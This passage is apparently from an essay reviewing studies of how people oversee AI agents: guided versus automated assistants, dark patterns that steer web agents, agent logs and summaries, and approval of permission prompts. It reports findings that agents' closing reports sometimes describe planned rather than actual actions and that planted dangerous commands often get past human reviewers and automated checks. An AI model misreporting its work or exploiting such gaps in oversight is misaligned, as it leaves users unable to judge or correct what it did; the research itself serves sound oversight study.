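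The second phase involved 22 people, who did not know that the research was about manipulation. Each did eight of the tasks alone, using made-up personal details, and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work. Participants could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping the rest. After each task they answered questions about what they had noticed and explained their reasoning in an interview.

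Everyone avoided four of the tricks under both arrangements: unnecessary extra steps, an overwhelming number of options, false deadlines and attempts to shame the user. The table shows the share of people who avoided each of the other twelve and what Operator did when it worked alone.

| What the page did | Person alone | Person watching Operator | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked a box in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked |
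| Asked a confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked |
| Added an extra item to the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked |
| Offered one thing and delivered another | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Used emotional language or images | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Interrupted repeatedly | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Disguised relevant information | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked |
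| Arranged the options to favour one | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Claimed false scarcity or popularity | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Misrepresented what other people chose | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided |
| Made optional registration look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked |

The column for people working alone is the strongest evidence against the premise, because it shows that people who do their own clicking do not necessarily read the page. They had no guide and no agent, and nothing happened on the page unless they clicked. Two-thirds still left the ticked box as it was, more than half fell for the confusing question, and four out of five missed the disguised information. Several said that they scan a page for anything that "jumps out" instead of reading it through. Others registered for an account they didn't need because websites usually require one.

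Participants did better when the page visibly differed from what they wanted. Seventy per cent noticed the extra item in the cart, and one said they would have removed it immediately because they had meant to buy only one. People seem to be good at catching a result that contradicts their goal but often miss a condition attached to it. Deleting the template in the shared folder is likewise easy to miss, because the task still appears to have succeeded.

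*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split. People and agents were both particularly susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted the more obvious tricks.

### Did supervision help people read?

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in ten, a tie at 100 per cent in four and a decline in two. An article from Northeastern University, where some of the researchers work, is less accurate. In *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, Tran reports that people fell for the tricks "even more often" when supervising, but avoidance rose from 72 to about 85 per cent on a simple average across the 16 tasks.

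Each of those percentages is based on about eleven people, so one person changes it by roughly nine points. The two declines therefore mean little. The drop on registration, for example, could be the difference between four people out of ten and three out of twelve. The gains on the ticked box and the confusing question are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The supervisors may have done better without reading more. Operator had already avoided eleven of the tricks when working alone, so on those tasks a supervisor could do well by leaving it to work. On the other five, including the ticked box and the confusing question, Operator tended to stop and ask, and participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from well-timed questions, and an agent that asked none might not have produced it.

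Skipping a task also counted as avoiding the trick. Participants often stopped Operator at the first sign of something unexpected, such as its failure to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them without their having to identify what was wrong. They also had less to lose by quitting than a user with a real order to place.

Participants' own reports are consistent with this. They said they had noticed no manipulation in 66 per cent of the 176 tasks they supervised and 59 per cent of the 176 they did alone, a difference of about a dozen tasks. Some of that difference may be because there was less to notice, since an agent that bypasses a trick never brings it to the centre of the screen. The interviews are better evidence of tunnelling. Four participants said that they had looked only at the product the agent chose, and so missed the false claims and emotional appeals attached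 to the others. Two inspected only the tab the agent had open. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised on returning to the page that they might be too small.

So supervision produced better outcomes and, if anything, made users less aware of what was on the page. That is fine for someone who only wants to avoid an unwanted charge, but it is a poor basis for consent, which requires the user to see what mattered.

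The good outcomes also depend on which agent does the work. *DECEPTICON: How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) presents 700 web tasks, each containing a trick. The tricks steered leading agents to the outcome the page's designer wanted in more than 70 per cent of the tasks, compared with an average of 31 per cent for people. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible. Operator's caution in 2025 therefore doesn't guarantee that its successors will be cautious, and a person who reads even moderately well may be a better defence against these tricks than the agent they are watching.

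### Watching two panels at once

Operator showed its supervisors a text account of its plan beside a live view of the browser, a layout many computer-use agents share. Eight of Tang and colleagues' 22 participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed an action because the screen changed while they were reading the text. Some gave up on the browser and followed only the plan.

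The text also told participants what the agent was doing but not why, and thirteen said they had to guess. One guessed that the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out the agent's reasons takes attention away from the web page, where the trick is.

A person can read an agent's log carefully and still be wrong about what is on the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a research system that shows a written log beside a live browser. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

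Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later redesigned the display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with the new version, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

On-screen guidance has an advantage here. The user looks only at the window where the action will take place and sees the contents of the cart directly, not through a log. If the assistant speaks its instructions, as Clicky does, the user's eyes can stay on the page. No agent can change the page by moving on to the next step while the user is still reading about the last one.

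Guidance also does better when the user isn't watching at all, which may be the more common case. Eight of the twelve participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. A person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A guided task waits until the user comes back, though even then they may not read anything.

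### Looking without reading

It would help if software could detect when a user has read the screen, and eye tracking is the obvious method to try. Dissanayake and colleagues tried it with 36 people, who each supervised a coding agent as it edited code directly in six short programming tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the code contained a flaw that the supplied tests did not catch, so people could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own test.

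They fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 flaws for which there was a usable result. In most tasks where they missed the flaw, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

Participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Across all tasks, their eyes paused less often when they fixed the flaw (147 times per minute) than when they missed it (167). But sixteen people had caught one flaw and missed the other, and the pattern reversed when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's two tasks. People's eyes can move in much the same way whether they are reading code closely or merely looking at it.

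Time was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairing it. They were not typing for 62 per cent of the time in the successful tasks, against 43 per cent in the others. The researchers learned nothing useful from keystroke rates or cursor movement. People who are reading carefully mostly just pause, which is hard to distinguish from being away from the computer.

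An obvious failure made people more alert, but only briefly. When the agent's code visibly failed in the task just before one with a hidden flaw, people fixed 12 of 24 flaws. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the result fits the finding that people look around more when markers are sometimes wrong. Users of a guide that never errs get no such reminders to check, but adding errors deliberately to keep them alert seems a poor way to build a trustworthy product.

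### What the arrow should point to

None of the studies discussed here, including that of Tang and colleagues, tested a pointing assistant on manipulative pages, so how its users would do can only be inferred. They would have a single page in front of them and control the mouse themselves, like the people who worked alone, but they would be following a path that something else had chosen, as the supervisors were. If people don't see the other products after an agent has clicked on one, an arrow resting on one product could have the same effect, and it is hard to see how pressing the button themselves would make users notice the others.

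The ticked box would be a particular problem because it takes effect when the user presses Continue. An assistant that points to Continue leads the user past the box, so the user shares the information without deciding to, even though they made every click themselves.

A marker can also help the user, because people reliably find what it marks. An assistant could outline the names of the selected files before it points to Delete, or the ticked box before it points to Continue. A user who relies on a screen reader would need the same information in words. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study similarly said that the agent should highlight the important terms instead of displaying its lengthy thoughts. The researchers propose marking the page to show which parts an agent has inspected and which ticked boxes or claims of scarcity it has flagged.

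This remedy is untested, and it can work only for facts the assistant recognises as important. An assistant that mistakes the budget template for an ordinary old file has no reason to single it out. It could outline all thirty-eight selected files, but the user would still have to read the whole list.

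## Judging the step: what users understand when guided and when the agent does the work

Suppose the user does read the whole list of selected files, including the budget template. The third premise of the argument for guidance is that a person who reads can judge the step. This user also needs to know how shared folders work and that the colleague still uses the template. An assistant can explain the software as it goes along, but it may have no way of finding out about the colleague.

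People can also misunderstand the evidence in front of them. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the hidden flaws. Some ran only generic checks that revealed nothing, and others found evidence of the flaw but misread it.

### Guidance against automation in Google Sheets and Figma

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing guidance against direct action. The researchers built two assistants and asked 20 people to use both in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program none of them had used before. One Sheets task was to find the five top products and chart their sales by region, and one Figma task was to design a web page with a login section and a display of products.

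AutoCopilot tried to do the whole task from a typed request. GuidedCopilot wrote step-by-step instructions, with pictures of the buttons and menus to look for. It also offered to do trivial steps itself, such as applying a sort filter or creating a blank frame. The user had to start each of these steps and could first correct the details the assistant had taken from the request.

| Result | GuidedCopilot | AutoCopilot |
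|---|---|---|
| Average share of the task completed, Sheets | 88.5% | 35.0% |
| Average share of the task completed, Figma | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy of the completed part, Sheets | 82.0% | 12.0% |
| Accuracy of the completed part, Figma | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| People who finished everything, Sheets | 11 of 20 | None |
| People who finished everything, Figma | 6 of 20 | None |
| Trial-and-error attempts, both programs | 89 | 192 |

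People also used trial and error for different purposes with the two tools. About three-quarters of the attempts with AutoCopilot involved undoing something it had done wrong, and six people gave up on it altogether. With GuidedCopilot, more than half the attempts were refinements, such as resizing a shape, and 15 per cent were corrections.

Eighteen of the 20 participants felt more in control with GuidedCopilot in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma. Nine said that the detailed instructions helped them verify the automated steps and avoid errors, which is the study's best support for the third premise. Someone who knows that the data should be sorted before it is charted can check the chart for that. Sixteen participants said that GuidedCopilot helped them learn the steps, and half applied what they had learned in Figma to later tasks.

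### Why the gap is so wide

Much of the difference comes from how badly AutoCopilot worked. It had to match each request to one of the functions that the researchers had written in advance. It could fail on requests with several parts. When asked to colour the quantities above 40 in one column, it sometimes coloured the entire sheet. Khurana and colleagues accepted such failures because they wanted to reproduce how automated assistants performed at the time.

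The scoring probably also helped GuidedCopilot. The researchers measured completion and accuracy against an ideal sequence of steps and software features, which is close to what a step-by-step guide teaches. Someone who made a decent chart by an unusual route could lose marks.

GuidedCopilot also combined guidance with automation. Khurana and colleagues did not test its parts separately, so the gains could have come from the instructions, the pictures, the automated steps or some combination. The pictures appeared in a chat panel, so people had to find the matching button themselves. One participant could not find VLOOKUP, a spreadsheet function that looks up a value in a table, and suggested highlighting part of the page with "click here". An assistant that marks the real button would solve that problem, so in this respect the study may understate what on-screen guidance can do.

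For the third premise, the biggest gap is that the researchers planted no harmful step, so nobody had to recognise that a sensible-looking instruction would do damage. AutoCopilot's mistakes were often as obvious as a spreadsheet in the wrong colour. The experiment is good evidence that guided people got more done and understood more of the process than people with a poor automated assistant, but it did not test whether they would refuse a bad step.

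Some kinds of guidance may even reduce understanding. *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations* (van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp, 2009) describes earlier research in which people sometimes performed worse with a "guided" interface than with one that made them think for themselves. A guided interface shows information that users would otherwise have to work out or remember, for instance by greying out unavailable moves. Following a mark on the screen is similar, since a person can learn which button comes next without learning why.

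A comment from Khurana and colleagues' follow-up study suggests the same thing. Ten people edited a picture in Photoshop with a version of GuidedCopilot that played short clips inside the program and skipped steps they had already done. A researcher secretly tracked each person's progress and chose what to show. All ten found the clips helpful for understanding the interface. One also liked that the instructions moved on by themselves: "I don't have to check if I completed that step." This is convenient, but it means the assistant, rather than the user, judges whether the step worked.

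### When the agent succeeds

Agents have improved a lot since that experiment. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) covers a repaired version of the OSWorld benchmark, on which agents once scored in the mid-50s. In August 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5, using only the graphical interface, at 86.0 per cent and the best agent system at 90.2 per cent. The news site gentic.news gives the human score as 72.4 per cent. The benchmark's 369 tasks include work in spreadsheets and creative programs, and a current agent could probably do most of what Khurana and colleagues asked of AutoCopilot.

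OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks. OpenAI reports that, with credit for partly finished work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1's scores on a modified version of the test as 77.9 per cent with partial credit and 41.7 per cent when only fully completed tasks count. So on long tasks a strong agent often gets most of the work right and some of it wrong. This makes its work harder to check than AutoCopilot's, where the failure was often obvious.

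Better agents would probably also appeal to more users. Even with AutoCopilot as it was, six of the 20 participants, mostly men who worked in computer science, preferred full automation. They thought it saved time, and they were comfortable repairing a flawed template in Figma. One said, "I don't care about how to make shapes in Figma." A participant over 55 preferred it because they had little patience for experimenting by hand.

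These users could still judge the result. Someone can look at a finished web page and see whether it has a login box and whether they like it, without knowing how to draw a rectangle. This reason for preferring automation gets stronger as agents become more reliable, while the eleven participants who found full automation "a gamble" would have less reason to avoid it.

How much guidance adds to a user's judgement therefore depends on whether mistakes are visible in the result. Mistakes in the layout of a web page mostly are. But a missing template leaves no gap in the file list of a tidied folder, and a spreadsheet total calculated from the wrong rows can look as good as a correct one. A user who took part in the steps has at least had a chance to notice such mistakes, while someone who sees only the result may have no sign of them.

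### Reading the screen by ear

Blind users usually rely on a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud one item at a time, and they move around with the keyboard. An arrow or a coloured outline is of no use to them. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses spoken keyboard instructions as guidance instead.

The assistant AskEase is an add-on for NVDA, a widely used screen reader for Windows. When the user asks a question, AskEase sends an AI model a screenshot with a red border around the item that has keyboard focus. It also sends details of that item and the current program, relevant passages from the software's documentation, and the recent conversation. The model replies with a numbered list of steps. The help window then closes and keyboard focus returns to where it was, so the user can step forwards and backwards through the instructions without leaving the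 document.

A user who gets stuck can press a key for help with the current step. AskEase then also sends the model a record of the keys the user pressed and the speech they heard, so the model can work out whether the user pressed the wrong shortcut or the right one failed. Two of the researchers, both beginners with NVDA, tried 45 tasks with the display switched off. They completed 18 by following the first answer and another 25 after asking for up to three rounds of revised guidance.

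Chen and colleagues then tested AskEase with 12 blind people, on features of Word or Excel that they did not know well. Each person had 20 minutes for two tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes for another two with their usual tools. They completed an average of 1.5 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools. On seven-point scales, they rated physical demand 1.25 points lower with AskEase, effort 1.42 points lower and frustration 1.58 points lower, and they rated their own performance 1.50 points higher. Mental demand was not among the significant reductions, so people may have had to think about as hard as they did with their usual tools, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a difference.

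The comparison was mainly between good and bad guidance. Eight people used a chat assistant as their usual tool, and three looked for online tutorials, which often told them to find things by sight or click with a mouse. Only one, a developer, used an agent that acted directly. His coding agent wrote Python scripts to do the Excel tasks, and he never opened Excel. The agent accidentally emptied the Excel file, and he could continue only after duplicating the file by hand.

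Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that step-by-step guidance is a safeguard. But the developer finished both tasks in just under eight minutes with the coding agent, despite the empty file, whereas with AskEase he finished only one in 20 minutes. He had the skill to recover, and an empty file causes an error that is hard to miss. If the agent had altered one column instead, he might never have found out, because he was not looking at the spreadsheet.

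Listening makes it harder to judge a step, and AskEase only partly solves this. Sighted people can get a rough idea of a list at a glance, but a screen reader user has to hear the items in order and remember them. At two seconds a name, the thirty-eight files in the shared folder would take over a minute to hear. Someone who moves down the list with the arrow keys will hear the template's name as they pass it, which could make them more likely to notice it than a sighted user following a marker. If they select everything with a shortcut, they may hear none of the names.

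Screen readers sometimes leave out information the user needs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a student wants page numbers at the bottom left of a Word document, but her screen reader announces the available styles only by number, with no indication of which one goes on the left. AskEase identifies the right option from the screenshot and, when she asks afterwards, confirms that the numbers are in the right place.

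The student now has an answer she could not have got from the screen reader, but the instruction and the confirmation came from the same system. If it misread the screen the first time, it could make the same mistake again. Of the 63 questions participants in the study asked AskEase, seven sought this kind of confirmation, such as "Is my current operation correct?" Some participants relied more on their own judgement. One said he compared the suggested steps with his own understanding and sometimes changed their order.

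A second source would help here, such as the program's own description of a selected item or a sighted colleague. Better labels in the software would also help, and Chen and colleagues argue that an assistant cannot replace them. For blind users, the third premise therefore depends partly on developers who don't work on the assistant but decide what the screen reader can announce.

### Feeling in control

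Most people felt more in control with GuidedCopilot, which is a reasonable argument for guidance. But people can feel in control of an action without being able to judge it. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world.

Researchers can measure people's sense of agency without asking about it directly. They ask people to estimate the time between a button press and a beep shortly afterwards. People tend to underestimate this gap when they press the button on purpose and overestimate it when something else moves their finger, so researchers can treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

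Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), used this method to study computer assistance. Twenty-four people moved a mouse pointer from the middle of the screen to whichever of two green targets they chose, and heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after hitting it. The computer helped by pulling the pointer towards the nearest target, at one of four strengths. At the highest strength, once the user had left the starting area, the pointer went to the target even if they stopped moving the mouse.

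| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 16.78 ms too short |
| Mild | 16.32 ms too short |
| Medium | 9.93 ms too long |
| High | 4.53 ms too long |

Mild help made no detectable difference to people's sense of agency, but it fell between mild and medium help. Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual decline as the help increased. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 70 to 86 milliseconds at each level, so the averages are a poor guide to any one person. Still, the result suggests that a computer can help to some extent before people stop feeling that an action is their own.

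In this experiment, users' sense of agency fell even though they chose the target themselves at every level of assistance. Coyle and colleagues designed the task so that the computer would almost never misread that choice. With on-screen guidance, the assistant picks the target and the user moves the mouse unaided, so the user might have a strong sense of agency over a choice they did not make.

The other experiment in the paper shows how much the sense of agency can depend on the body. Eighteen people caused a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, which had a sensor on it. Tapping the arm made the action and the beep seem about 109 milliseconds closer together, compared with 43 for the key. Neither task involved any judgement, so the stronger sense of agency can't have come from better judgement.

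It is also uncertain how this measure relates to questionnaire answers, such as those in Khurana and colleagues' study. Bergström and co-authors (2022) point out that the two may measure different senses of control. Neither measures whether the user would catch a mistake. Yan's participants, for instance, felt highly in control even under the least protective design. A sense of control may be valuable in itself, since people dislike software that seems to act on its own, but it is poor evidence that they have judged what they are doing.

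### Checking the work afterwards

A user who lets an agent act without asking can still judge the result. This has advantages over approving each click, because the user can review everything at once, at a convenient time, and see what the agent did instead of what it proposed. To judge the result, the user needs a record that shows what went wrong.

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked the Magentic-UI agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six people. Only three noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer. Another person saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust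 it anyway.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. Twelve people looked at finished tasks and said whether each answer was correct.

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
- **Citation** gave the answer with a short written justification, in which the underlined phrases opened screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, and the assumptions the agent had made.

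| Summary | Wrong answers people caught | Right answers people accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The summaries covered different tasks, so some of the differences may be due to how hard the errors were to find. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and compare the right things, and still copy down the wrong price. Similarly, it can sort files by date to delete the old ones, and still select the wrong files.

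People felt lost when the process was hidden, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the display to link the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four. Their accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the original display and 77.1 per cent with the new one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48.

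That small gain of two correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The time per error caught fell modestly, from 271 to 230 seconds. People's confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, which was higher than their confidence when they correctly rejected an answer with the new display (4.2).

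The checklist may have misled participants. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent was wrong about having met a requirement. This is realistic, because an automatic checklist could repeat the agent's mistakes. The participants were also in a better position than most users. They had the web open beside them and many redid the task, though several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

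### What an agent's summary leaves out

Many users will read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 actions. The average message referred to about one action in eleven. An AI model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name the types of action, such as reading a file or running a command. Summaries of sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete than the rest.

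A summary should leave some things out, such as a list of every file the agent opened. The count also exaggerates the omissions somewhat, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated all the tests" could describe twenty edits and count as one. "I removed the old files" is just as general, but the user needs to know which files the agent removed. Actions that matter this much are rare and easily lost in a summary. In the logs, 1,148 actions, about 0.3 per cent, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

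Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether the closing message describes what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They turned the plan, the log and the message into sequences of action types. They measured the share of the message's sequence that appears, in order, in the plan, and subtracted the share that appears in the log. A positive score means the message matches the plan more closely than the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If its message reports an edit and a test run, the whole message matches the plan and half of it matches the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

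The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message to the user tended to resemble the plan instead of the work, though messages did not generally match the plan better than the work. This is a problem because users most need an accurate account when the agent has done something unexpected. A user who checks the message against the plan they approved may also miss the departure, because the two may match.

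Having another AI model do the check might not help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model from 2025 to judge whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had marked 37 of those as supported. They therefore drew no conclusions about how often agents' messages are false. A stronger model might do better.

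Experienced users do more than review the agent's work at the end. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they also set limits in advance, worked on the plan with the agent and watched it as it ran. Users can become less attentive to all of these when things go well. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked an AI system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Another began checking again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

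The list of assumptions was the most promising part of the redesigned records. Participants praised it, and two used it to find errors in the second study. For the shared folder, the list might include "I assumed that nobody needs files unchanged since 2023." A user can judge that sentence without knowing anything about file systems, and it might well remind them of the colleague who opens the template in January. A guide could show the assumption beside the Delete button, before the user deletes the template. If an agent showed it only after emptying the folder, the user would have to look for a backup.

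## Approving by prompt: how often users catch a dangerous action

An agent that has to ask before deleting files from the shared folder gives the user one more chance to remember the colleague and the budget template. Confirmation prompts are the main alternative to on-screen guidance for people who want an agent's speed without giving up every decision. They help only if people read them, and researchers had reason to doubt that long before AI agents existed.

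### Warnings before AI agents

When a prompt keeps appearing and nothing bad follows, ignoring it becomes a sensible habit, but that habit is dangerous when the prompt warns of a real threat. In the 2010s, Anderson, Vance and co-authors used brain scans to study this habituation and found that visual areas of the brain respond less when the same security warning reappears.

Some people ignore prompts from the start. Before installing an app, Android phones in 2011 listed the permissions it requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of another 25. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3 per cent of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42 per cent of the laboratory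 group did not know that permissions existed.

Browser warnings worked better. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, collected records of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through between 9 and 23 per cent of the warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). When the browser could not verify a site's identity, Firefox users continued 33 per cent of the time and Chrome users 70.2 per cent. Part of that gap may exist because Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. Google later redesigned the Chrome warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent.

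Nearly all the warnings about malicious software were correct, but many of the warnings about a site's identity were for harmless sites that had been set up incorrectly. An agent's permission prompts are more like the identity warnings, because most of them concern routine commands.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of how people answer an agent's permission prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

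The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Auto mode alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
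| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Those six were among the 116 commands that got past the check. At their usual rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of them. Commands that the check misses may well be harder for people to catch too.

It also matters who makes the final decision. If the check had only flagged commands and the testers had then decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped just 137. They would probably have looked harder at a flagged command, although Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt. In one of Yan's groups, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Users approved 46 per cent of those seven, compared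 with 40 per cent in the group that answered all eighteen prompts. Users who saw fewer prompts were therefore no stricter, but eighteen prompts may be too few for habituation to matter much, and the prompts did not show that the model had flagged any action as suspicious.

In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The decline may reflect habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the decline may come from testers who were hasty from the start.

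Habituation during the test can't explain most of the misses, even if it explains the whole decline. About 83 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early, before they had much chance to tire, approved it. They may have brought the habit from their normal work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

There is good evidence that test environments have this effect. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which more than 40 per cent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a browser warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53 per cent of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did. Developers protecting their own projects might therefore do better than 13.6 per cent. But the testers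 knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

A recorded press also doesn't show whether the user judged badly or approved by accident. The study covers only one product, and the company that tested it wanted to change the product's default. I expect the large gap between people and the check would remain if the study were repeated on real projects, but the exact figures might not.

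### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate alone shows very little about how often users catch dangerous actions. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only that one, would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. Claude Code's users refuse about 30 in a thousand, so at least 29 of their refusals would be of harmless commands. Their approval rate would round to 97 per cent whether or not they refused the dangerous one.

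| In 1,000 prompts, one of them dangerous | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Reviewer who refuses 30 and catches the danger | 1 | 29 | 97.0% |
| Reviewer who refuses 30 and misses the danger | 0 | 30 | 97.0% |
| Person who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and a person who never reads the prompts differ by a tenth of a percentage point. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know which prompts should have been refused, and can do so by planting a dangerous command.

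In the same product, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must come from what they are judging, because a harmless plan can still be wrong, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Still, users evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them quite often.

### How careful developers say they are

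*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64 per cent of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review.

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of everyone else, a difference too small to mean much. This is worrying because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

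Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also answer more prompts.

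Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added and removed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands. The survey can't show why. Careful people may be more inclined to inspect diffs, or diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check.

In a second survey, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent that they skim them, and 21 per cent that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

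These self-reports are hard to reconcile with a 13.6 per cent catch rate, unless people overrate their own care or careful reading often isn't enough. In the same survey, about 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is sensible, but it may help explain the low catch rate, because a dangerous request that doesn't look like one of these would get less scrutiny.

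### Dangers that look like routine

A public browser game gives a rough idea of which commands people recognise as dangerous. Players act as the reviewer for a coding agent and approve or deny its commands against the clock. Wauters (2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* and found that the average player missed a third of the threats.

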